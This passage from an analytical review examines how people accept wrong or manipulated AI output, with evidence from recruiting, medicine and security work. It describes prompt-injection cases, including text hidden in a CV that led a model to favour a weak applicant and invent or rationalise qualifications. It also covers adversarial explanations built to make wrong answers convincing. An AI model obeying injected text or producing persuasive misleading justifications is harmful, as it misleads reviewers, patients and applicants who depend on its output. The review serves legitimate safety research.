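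"Expert" here means having a technical background, not expertise in hiring or medicine, so the comparison isn't quite one of experts with novices either. The researchers gave the coding tasks to people with a relevant background, so professionals and general users probably did a different mix of tasks. In the software package task, no professional noticed anything, while 8.1% of general users did, which would be three people out of 37. It is fairer to say that technical expertise gave no visible protection. That is no reason to replace skilled analysts with beginners, but it is still worrying for an organisation that relies on their skill.

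Finally, Li and colleagues measured whether participants noticed anything odd, not whether they relied on the agent. They do not report how many participants chose the candidate whom the agent had ranked too high. Someone who noticed nothing odd might still have chosen another candidate after reading the CVs, so the noticing rate of 8.6% does not mean that the other 91.4% accepted the agent's ranking. In the email task, participants had nothing to accept, because the agent sent and deleted the messages itself.

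### Explanations for wrong answers

Fan and colleagues studied a narrower attack, in which the adversary controls only the explanation that accompanies a wrong answer. They recruited 205 participants from a US university and an online labour market, and showed each participant 40 exam-style multiple-choice questions, each with an answer and an AI-written explanation. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong and had explanations written to make them convincing. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason, which could be the explanation, their own knowledge or their general view of AI.

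The researchers measured the attack by subtracting average trust in right answers from average trust in wrong ones. A result near zero means readers trusted both about equally, and a positive result means they trusted the wrong answers more.

In about 65% of cases, participants said they had relied on the explanation. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fan and colleagues conclude that adversarial explanations preserve nearly all the trust that correct ones produce.

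That conclusion is too strong for readers in general, since the comparison leaves out many of the people who spotted the errors. Someone who knew an answer was wrong would tend to cite their own knowledge as the reason, and so would not count among those who relied on the explanation. When people relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all questions, right answers scored about 0.37 higher on the seven-point scale. Readers could tell right from wrong to some extent, but that is a small margin for an organisation that relies on human review.

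The attack also worked better on some types of question than the average suggests. On questions rated as easy, wrong answers scored 3.69 and right ones 4.98, but on hard questions wrong answers scored 0.20 higher than right ones. Wrong answers also scored higher in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76) and in business (5.07 against 4.56), but about a point lower in mathematics, history and law. People who could work out or remember the answer could check the explanation against it.

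The explanations that earned the most misplaced trust resembled ordinary expert writing. For one combination of features, wrong answers scored 0.91 higher than right ones. But the researchers' scheme allowed for 126 combinations. If the ratings were spread evenly, each combination would have only about 45 ratings of wrong answers and 15 of right ones, so some could rank near the top by chance.

Nobody in the experiment saw a wrong answer without an explanation, so it can't show how much the explanation added. Danry and colleagues made that comparison with 1,192 people, who each judged 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". An AI system then gave its verdict, and the participants could revise their rating. Half of them saw only the verdict, while the others also saw a short explanation. About half of the AI feedback was deceptive.

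False verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. Trusting AI less, or scoring well on a test of resisting one's first impulse, did not reliably protect people. An explanation influenced by an adversary may leave users worse off than a verdict alone, even though designers often add explanations to help users catch mistakes.

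Readers did resist logically invalid explanations, whose reasons would not support the conclusion even if true. Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. This would help if an assistant told an analyst to close an incident for an irrelevant reason, but not if it said the traffic was expected because the suspicious address belonged to a supplier. That argument is reasonable, so the analyst would have to discover that the address does not belong to a supplier.

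Both experiments measured what people thought. Danry and colleagues recorded changes in belief, while Fan and colleagues recorded trust without giving participants a decision to make. The sample question from their survey is about trust in the explanation, but the researchers interpret the score as willingness to rely on the answer. What people think may not predict what they do, as with the pilots and the false engine fire.

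Fan and colleagues' data also bear on the feedback loop that the same three researchers proposed in 2025, in which visible errors erode the trust an attack depends on. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, far more than any usable assistant would produce, but average trust fell only from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 at the end. Ratings were lower after a run of answers that the participant had distrusted, so the loop operated when people suspected errors, but it was weak overall because they so often failed to suspect them.

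### Which readers were most affected

Fan and colleagues identify younger people, less educated people and those who already trusted AI as the most vulnerable. Participants aged 18 to 24 rated wrong answers 0.14 lower than right ones, compared with 0.60 lower among those aged 45 to 54. The gap was 0.56 for people with a bachelor's degree and 0.19 for those with less education.

People who already trusted AI also trusted wrong answers more than other groups did, at 4.61, but their trust in right answers was 5.78. This gap of 1.17 is wider than for any age group or level of education, so they distinguished right answers from wrong ones unusually well, although they trusted both more. Whether they would make worse operators depends on how much trust a person needs before acting, which the experiment did not measure.

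Li and colleagues found the reverse for age and education. In their tasks, people under 35 noticed something odd more often than older people (9.4% against 5.5%), and people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed less often than those without (4.6% against 10.7%). Perhaps education helps people with exam questions because it teaches them the answers, but doesn't help them notice an odd spelling or an inflated price. This evidence does not justify choosing reviewers by age or degree.

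Participants who had rated themselves good at spotting AI errors noticed attacks about as often as those who had not. Li and colleagues put more weight on attitudes during the task. People who found the agent's output inconsistent with their expectations reported something odd in 24.3% of tasks, against 6.9% for the rest, and people with low trust in the output also reported something odd more often. But participants gave these ratings in the same questionnaire in which they reported anything odd, so noticing the problem may have caused the low trust.

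It is more useful to distinguish people who had independent knowledge of the answer from people who had only the explanation. An employer can use the display and the time allowed to influence which group any operator falls into. The same analyst may have independent knowledge of one incident and none of the next.

### What persuasion experiments imply for operators

The largest of these studies concerned political opinions and charitable giving. Hackenburg and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, first published it in June 2026. In four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI system or a human persuader, or a neutral chat for comparison. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions.

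Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Elite debaters moved agreement 8.3 points more than the neutral chat, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6%.

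Much of the advantage seems to have come from the amount of information the AI systems provided. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate.

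Participants were also poor at telling when a persuader had misled them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05). This result matters most for operators because it suggests that an analyst can't rely on intuition to notice false details in a long, specific summary. It also suggests that a shorter summary with fewer claims might be less persuasive as well as quicker to check.

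The evidence on unwarranted confidence is indirect. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and controlling for these differences did not reduce the AI systems' persuasive advantage. Confident wording therefore doesn't seem to explain why AI was more persuasive than people, but it could still matter when an operator reads a single recommendation.

But a shift of 13 points on an opinion scale doesn't measure how often an analyst would close a serious incident. The participants were discussing policy questions, which no log file can settle. They had no professional duty to get the answer right, and they spent a median of 14 minutes talking to a system that its operators had instructed to persuade them. An analyst may read only one paragraph and be able to open the original alert with one click. Prior knowledge might also protect the analyst, although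 in these experiments it only narrowed the AI's advantage over human persuaders.

Other differences favour the attacker. A persuader has to change someone's mind, but an analyst who asks an assistant for a severity rating may have no opinion yet and is inclined to accept one. The AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by a follow-up survey five to ten months later. That decline matters for an election campaign but hardly for an incident the analyst closed within a minute of reading the summary.

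### A recruiting test without a recruiter

Wirth invented three applicants for a data science job and had two versions of the language model Qwen 3 30B each recommend one. One version reasons step by step before it answers. The strongest applicant had a doctorate in computational linguistics and relevant experience. The weakest had a business degree and had worked as a supermarket cashier. When no CV had been tampered with, both versions recommended the strongest applicant.

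Wirth then hid text in the weakest applicant's CV instructing the model to favour him, and both versions recommended him. The standard version credited him with experience of programming tools that his CV did not support, an error that a recruiter could find by comparing the letter with the CV. The reasoning version invented no technical skills but argued that a native German speaker would fit the company better, a judgement that is much harder to disprove. When Wirth made the hidden instructions more elaborate and less logical, the reasoning version followed them but left traces of them in its letter that could alert a careful reader.

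The test shows that text in a CV can reverse a model's ranking and that the two versions can defend the result differently. Wirth presents it as a demonstration of a possible risk, with no repeated trials to show how often it would happen. He also argues that the reasoning version's letter would be harder for a human reviewer to see through. This is plausible, and Danry and colleagues' results on explanations give it some support, but no reviewer read the letters. Li and colleagues' published results do not test the claim either, because their participants chose between candidates but the results cover only whether they noticed anything odd.

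Recruiters with three CVs would probably see within a minute that the letter recommends a cashier over a computational linguist, but recruiters with 300 applications might read only the letter. The acceptance rate could be close to zero in the first group and high in the second, although the model's output was the same.

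## Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have shown wrong AI output to the professionals who would have to act on it, which Wirth's recruiting test did not do. A clinical case usually has a known answer, such as a biopsy result or the agreed opinion of senior specialists, so researchers can count the decisions that bad advice made wrong. Most of these experiments imitate accidental failure, since the researchers decide which advice will be wrong but do not choose the errors to serve an attacker's purpose.

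### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious it looks. Next to each image was a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. To make the product seem credible, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

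*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, breaks the results down by experience. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

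The ten correct suggestions at the start gave people reason to trust the system. An adversary can build the same trust by not tampering with an accurate system until the case they want to influence.

Those were commission errors. Taib and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to study omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. This fits the attentional explanation of automation bias. It also suggests advice to double-check the AI's prompts would not prevent such errors, because a missed cancer has no prompt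 to check.

The study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But the same people also read the cases without AI, an advantage over the larger experiment, so the fall of 32 percentage points measures the harm relative to unaided reading. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists always had a suggestion. The gap between 79.7% and 19.8% therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and the radiologists' unaided accuracy is unknown.

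### Physicians given flawed AI advice

Larger and newer studies have extended the finding to other specialties. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin's *From model failure to system harm* (2026). Some clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the AI's advice, which might have exposed the bias but did not significantly protect them. DHInsights reports that in a *Nature Medicine* study of skin lesions, adding an explanation to an AI prediction did more harm than good in some situations. Both results agree with Danry and colleagues' finding that explanations can make false verdicts more convincing.

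The most direct test with a language model is a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) or conventional sources. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

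Three physicians scored each participant's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the participant was in. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants given flawed advice also got their first-choice diagnosis right less often, by an adjusted 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

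These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. Only three of the six cases in the second group contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they occurred. The averages also include participants who did not read the advice, since only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

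The trial shows that these physicians, after 20 hours of training, were still vulnerable to errors deliberately inserted into the advice. It does not show that the training was useless because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have done worse.

*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler judgement on a larger group. In the study, 223 physicians and nurses judged whether photographs of wounds showed maceration, which is skin damage from prolonged moisture. They first judged images without AI, then made 1,338 decisions with AI recommendations, some of which were wrong.

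Correct advice raised the odds of a correct decision tenfold compared with incorrect advice. The abstract calls this "ten times more likely" to decide correctly, but odds are not probabilities. Someone who is right half the time with incorrect advice has odds of one to one, which would rise to ten to one, or a 91% chance of being right, with correct advice. That is still a very large effect, and larger than the effect of any participant characteristic the researchers reported. Good performance without AI multiplied the odds by 2.44, and longer work experience by 1.89. Trust in AI had no significant effect.

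The participants may have been unusually trusting because of how the researchers briefed them. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, an earlier paper by Kücking's group on a similar study, mentions that participants knew they would receive recommendations but not that these could be wrong. However, Skitka told her students that the aid could fail, and most still followed it.

### How much experience protects

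The 2026 simulation by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gives the most encouraging result for experienced staff. Twenty radiology residents, doctors training as specialists, read written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Every case came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each resident to one of two sets, so that everyone saw some sound estimates and some false ones. The false estimates differed from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points.

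| Readers and task | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, grading mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, same task | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists, same task | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Early-stage residents, choosing what to do next from a written report (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
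| Advanced residents, same task | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Early-stage residents' accuracy fell by 32 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17.3 to 46.7) when the estimates were false. For malignant cases, they recommended the right next step in 23 of 25 decisions with sound estimates but only 12 of 25 with false ones. Advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed.

The two studies seem to disagree, since fourth- and fifth-year residents resisted wrong advice in one and very experienced radiologists were swayed by it in the other. I would not expect residents to be better at this than their seniors, so the results more likely differ because the tasks did.

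A written report states the relevant findings in words, so a well-trained reader can check the estimate against them at once, whereas on a mammogram the reader has to find the evidence before weighing it. With only ten advanced residents, the confidence interval also includes a loss of up to 11 points, and the study cannot separate the effect of the rotation from that of the extra years.

The early-stage residents rated their confidence in the false estimates at a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the sound ones, so many seem to have sensed a problem. Across both groups, when residents graded a case correctly despite a false estimate, they still chose the next step that matched the estimate 19.4% of the time. In those cases they acted against evidence they had judged correctly, as the pilots did with the false engine fire.

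### Whether wrong advice is worse than none

Comparing how clinicians perform with right and wrong advice is useful for studying attacks, because an attacker replaces right advice with wrong advice. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system also needs to know how clinicians perform without it.

In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, general practitioners judged skin lesions before and after receiving fictitious AI advice. Wrong advice reduced correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, yet the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. Correct advice improved diagnoses by 13 to 17 points.

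The effect can be much smaller. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, a study of antidepressant choice, clinicians' accuracy was 0.357 without a recommendation and 0.299 with a wrong one. Correct recommendations raised accuracy by less, to 0.384, and that gain was not significant.

It is also unclear how much of this is specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A forged note from a senior colleague might therefore mislead one doctor as effectively as a manipulated AI recommendation. The AI system is a more attractive target for an adversary mainly because many doctors use the same one.

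### Tampered scans and manipulated models

In all these experiments only the advice was wrong, so a clinician who ignored it could still find the right answer from the evidence. A clinician could not do this if an adversary had altered the evidence.

In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues altered chest CT scans, adding signs of lung cancer to some and removing them from others. Radiologists and screening software misread most of the altered scans. Warning the radiologists about the tampering helped only partly. Zhou and colleagues (2021) altered mammograms in a similar way, and a diagnostic program misclassified most of the images it had previously classified correctly. Radiologists who looked for signs of tampering recognised only some of the altered mammograms, and their success rates varied widely.

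A second radiologist who reads the same altered file adds little protection, as does an analyst who rereads a manipulated summary. A new scan, an earlier scan from another archive or a test that does not depend on imaging would be a useful check.

Altering a scan requires access to it, which a hospital can restrict. A language model that reads referral letters and patient messages is easier to reach, for the same reason as the assistant in the security operations centre. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite studies in which prompt injection and fabricated clinical facts substantially altered the output of medical language models. Those studies did not measure how clinicians would respond to the altered output. Qazi's trial did measure clinicians' responses, but to errors that the researchers had written. Together, the findings make it plausible that an attacker could mislead clinicians by manipulating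 a model. Their results cannot be multiplied to give a success rate, because a manipulated model may produce cruder or subtler errors than a physician would write for a trial.

Hospitals can't count on clinicians to notice that a system has gone wrong, either. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that researchers then examined 38,455 hospital stays and found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, which gives them little chance to judge a system's overall accuracy. If they missed a failure on that scale in a model nobody had tampered with, they would be even less likely to notice tampering that affected only a few chosen patients.

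### What AI adds in ordinary use

The trials supporting clinical AI are much larger than those against it. The best evidence in its favour comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez describes the trial's three published analyses.

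In a trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The final results, published in 2026, covered interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. If AI support had led radiologists to overlook dangerous tumours, the rate of interval cancers should have risen. It was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

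MASAI is serious evidence against the claim that automation bias makes AI-supported screening unsafe in general. Readers in Taib's study did far worse on cancers that the AI had missed, but in MASAI, which took place in a real screening programme, the extra cancers found with AI outnumbered any missed because of automation bias.

Colonoscopy offers similar evidence. In a trial of 685 patients, software that marks possible growths during the procedure raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. However, using the software may make doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. In four Polish centres, the detection rate in procedures done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the software came into routine use. The comparison was not randomised and covered only the three months before and after the change, so a difference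 in the patients could explain the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, they have become less able to catch what the software misses.

The benefits are less clear when the AI offers a conclusion instead of marking a spot. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose complex written cases with or without GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, well above the physicians who could consult it.

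One response is that clinicians should defer to AI more. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, a 2024 study by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, makes this point in its title. It may well be right about systems that fail only by accident. But if a hospital persuaded its staff to override the AI less often, an attacker could mislead them through it more easily, unless the only overrides they dropped were those where the AI was right.

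Reviews of multiple studies are inconclusive. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 meta-analysis of clinicians working with language models, which found possible benefits that varied by task and substantial uncertainty across outcomes. A survey of 55 intervention studies found mixed clinical effects and poor reporting.

Sánchez hypothesises that the effort of checking explains the pattern. A doctor can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This fits the verification-cost model well, but it applies mainly to commission errors. When software fails to mark a tumour, the doctor has to search the whole image to find it, which is as much work as having no software.

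### How a good average can hide a chosen error

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports how often clinicians switched to an AI system's diagnosis when it differed from their own. Clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first alone and then with the AI's diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases, and they switched to the AI's answer in 395 of them (79.2%). Specialist professors switched in 65.8% of disagreements, senior residents in 84.0% and junior residents in 79.7%.

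The final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of cases where clinicians accepted the AI's answer and 31.7% of cases where they rejected it. With AI support, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. The AI's answer was correct in 33 of those 46 cases, so at most 13 came from following bad advice.

The figures also give a rough acceptance rate for wrong advice. Clinicians accepted a wrong answer from the AI 16 times. Another 33 times, they rejected its answer and ended with a correct diagnosis, so the AI must have been wrong. When their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's, they therefore followed at most about a third of its wrong answers (16 of 49). By the same reasoning, they followed at least 84% of its right ones. Their reliance was closer to appropriate than in most of the experiments with planted errors.

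The net gain was 338 correct diagnoses. An adversary would have had to spoil another 338 assessments, about a quarter of the total, to cancel that gain, but only one to harm a particular patient. Even at an acceptance rate of one third, trying to harm that patient would be worthwhile for the adversary.

A screening trial is no better at revealing this kind of attack. If an adversary had caused radiologists in MASAI's AI group to miss 1% of the cancers they would otherwise have found, the detection rate would have fallen from 6.4 to about 6.34 per 1,000, well inside the trial's confidence interval of 5.7 to 7.1. Assuming the two groups were equal in size, three or four women's cancers would have been missed, and the published conclusion would have been the same.

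MASAI estimates the average benefit of the software given the errors it makes by itself, at the rates at which they occur, whereas the planted-error experiments estimate what happens when the advice is wrong. A hospital can therefore reasonably adopt the system for its average benefit and still need protection against manipulated advice. The workload saving matters here because part of it comes from removing human readings that might have caught a manipulated result.

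### From test cases to patients

Planted-error experiments have weaknesses that could make their results too high or too low. The participants knew that no patient would suffer, which may have made them careless. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues collected anonymous answers through an online form, so they could not tell how long residents spent on a case or whether they looked anything up. A doctor at work might also discover the error by examining the patient, asking a colleague or waiting a day.

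The error rate was also unrealistic. Wrong advice accompanied 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, half the cases in one group of Qazi's trial and half the residents' decisions in the breast-imaging simulation. Sánchez concludes that such studies show that clinicians are susceptible but don't measure how large the effect is in practice. That is fair, but the unrealistic error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate the danger, because participants who see frequent errors have more reason to be suspicious than a doctor whose system has been right for months.

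Using a simulated AI is less of a problem for questions about security. Critics can reasonably object that the researchers' invented suggestions do not resemble a real product's mistakes, but an attacker's suggestions would not resemble those mistakes either.

Some evidence comes from real care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment. That acceptance rate is well below those in the mammogram experiment but still substantial.

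*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a randomised trial. An algorithm did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments, but it is weaker than that. If the chatbot was usually right, physicians who followed it and physicians who reasoned for themselves would often have written much the same thing, so only the cases where it was wrong could show whether physicians were copying it.

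A study in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics did track whether clinicians accepted a language model's errors. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, reviewers examined 1,469 patient visits in which clinicians had the model's advice, and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final clinical record, an acceptance rate of about 58%. Some clinicians may have reached the same wrong decision on their own, so the model did not necessarily cause all 67. In another 118 visits (8.0%), existing risks were fully mitigated.

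In a later randomised trial of 9,691 patients, the researchers found no significant difference in the share whose treatment had failed after 14 days, and attributed no serious adverse events to the system. Clinicians often accepted accidental errors, but these caused no measurable harm overall, perhaps because many were minor or because the model's good advice offset them. Researchers cannot ethically plant dangerous advice in the care of real patients, so estimates of how often doctors would follow it must continue to come from simulations.

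## Evidence from security work

The evidence from security work is thinner than the evidence from medicine. Much of it describes what people do with AI tools, and less of it measures how often those tools mislead them. This is probably partly because mistakes are harder to confirm in security work. Doctors can often find out later whether AI advice was right, from a biopsy or from how the patient does, but when a security analyst closes an alert by mistake, the analyst and any researcher observing may never find out.

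### What analysts ask an AI assistant

eSentire is a company that monitors other organisations' networks around the clock. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 queries that 45 of its analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months from May 2023. Nearly a third of the queries (31%) concerned commands, and analysts mostly wanted to know what a command did. Another 22% asked the model to write or polish text, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

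Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to interpret evidence but made the decisions themselves. The queries support the first claim better than the second. When an analyst asked what a command did, the answer often also included the command's likely purpose, warnings about suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps. An analyst who reads that a command belongs to a routine software update has little reason to ask whether it is malicious. The 4% figure therefore probably understates how often the model's answers affected a decision.

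The study can't show how often analysts followed the model, because the researchers classified only the queries, not the answers, and didn't measure whether investigations ended correctly. They did notice that one analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, while two others met apparent errors and kept using it for months. Three people are too few to show which reaction is more common. The queries also provide no information about wrong answers that nobody noticed.

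These analysts were safer in one respect than the analyst in the security operations centre example. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, so analysts had to copy in whatever they wanted explained, and they had the original in front of them when they read the answer. An assistant that collects the evidence itself saves that effort but removes the easiest check, which is comparing the answer with the original.

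The 45 analysts were volunteers. Thirty-four used the model only lightly, while one sent about 600 queries. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the study as a preprint from a single organisation that has not yet been replicated. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that supported the work, says on its page *AI cybersecurity study* that the next phase will cover two years of data and compare the logs with analysts' own accounts of their experience.

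Other researchers have looked at summaries, which are closer to what the assistant in the example produces. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working security operations centre, describes an earlier study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by a language model alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. When analysts and the model worked together, the summaries took less effort and were more readable and consistent. Because the model left out details even without an adversary, an omission caused by an adversary would not look unusual.

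Practitioners are aware of the danger. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) is a study of 25 people who work in security operations centres. Participants said that conventional tools give analysts too many false alarms, but that as they delegate more to language models, they worry more about missing attacks through over-reliance. This awareness may not protect them, as it did not protect the pilots who shut down a healthy engine. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe that vendors increasingly market autonomous AI products for these centres, although there is little research on how practitioners use such tools.

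None of these studies gave analysts deliberately manipulated advice, and none reports how often analysts accepted wrong advice of any kind. Any estimate for alert triage therefore has to come from another field, such as the mammogram experiments. That estimate could be too high, because analysts can often check the original log, which records what happened in words, or too low, because they handle many more cases in a shift.

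### Two ways of running air defence

Air-defence crews do a similar job with much less time. They decide whether an object on a screen is hostile, and a computer gives them its own classification. CSET compares two American systems to show that an organisation's doctrine, training and procedures can make operators more or less inclined to follow the machine. It describes the US Army's use of the Patriot missile system as biased towards the automation, and the US Navy's use of AEGIS, which defends ships, as biased towards the human.

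Patriot's best-known failures came during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had misclassified the Tornado as an incoming missile. A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Such a protocol suits a heavy missile attack, when a few seconds of doubt could be fatal, but is much less suitable when most aircraft in the area are friendly.

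In the disaster associated with AEGIS, by contrast, the crew had correct data from the machine but acted on a mistaken human account of it. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system had tracked the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. CSET concludes that organisations can reduce automation bias but that mishaps remain possible, especially when operators are under stress.

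An adversary could exploit the two doctrines in different ways. A false classification may be enough to mislead crews that normally follow the machine. Against crews that normally trust their own judgement, an adversary might do better by confusing them or giving them reasons to doubt an accurate display. But two case histories are not enough to establish how much of the difference came from doctrine, because Patriot and AEGIS crews faced different threats from different places, and the disasters were 15 years apart.

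Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who also co-wrote the CSET report, studied individual experience in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). In their experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from either a human or an AI system, which the researchers described as either more competent or less competent.

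People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance on the AI also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be. CSET describes a similar pattern in research on other technologies, where people who know nothing about a technology can reject it and those who know a little can become overconfident.

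If the same pattern holds for operators, a short introductory course could make some sceptics rely on the system too much. The experiment doesn't establish this, because Horowitz and Kahn could randomly assign the advice but not participants' experience with AI, and people who know a lot about AI may differ from others in many ways. The participants were also members of the public, without the training or rules of engagement that guide a real crew.

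### Programmers who use AI assistants

Two early experiments seem to disagree about whether AI assistants make code less secure, even though a programmer usually has more time than an air-defence crew and all the evidence is in the code.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

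Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues found little effect in *Lost at C* (2023). They asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Students with an assistant, also based on Codex, produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one.

The tasks explain much of the disagreement. In terms of the checking model, an ordinary test had a fair chance of exposing an error in Sandoval's experiment but almost none in Perry's. Perry's participants had to do things such as encrypt a message. A program can encrypt and decrypt perfectly while using a method that an attacker could break, so the programmer has to know which methods are weak. In Sandoval's task, many memory errors also make the program crash or give wrong results, so a student had some chance of finding them by running it.

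Perry and colleagues also judged whether each solution was secure, while Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs relative to the amount of code. If people with an assistant write more code, the total number of bugs can rise while the rate stays level. Both experiments were small and used models that have since been replaced, so the rates are weak evidence about current tools. The difference between errors that show up when the program runs and errors that do not is likely to remain relevant for longer.

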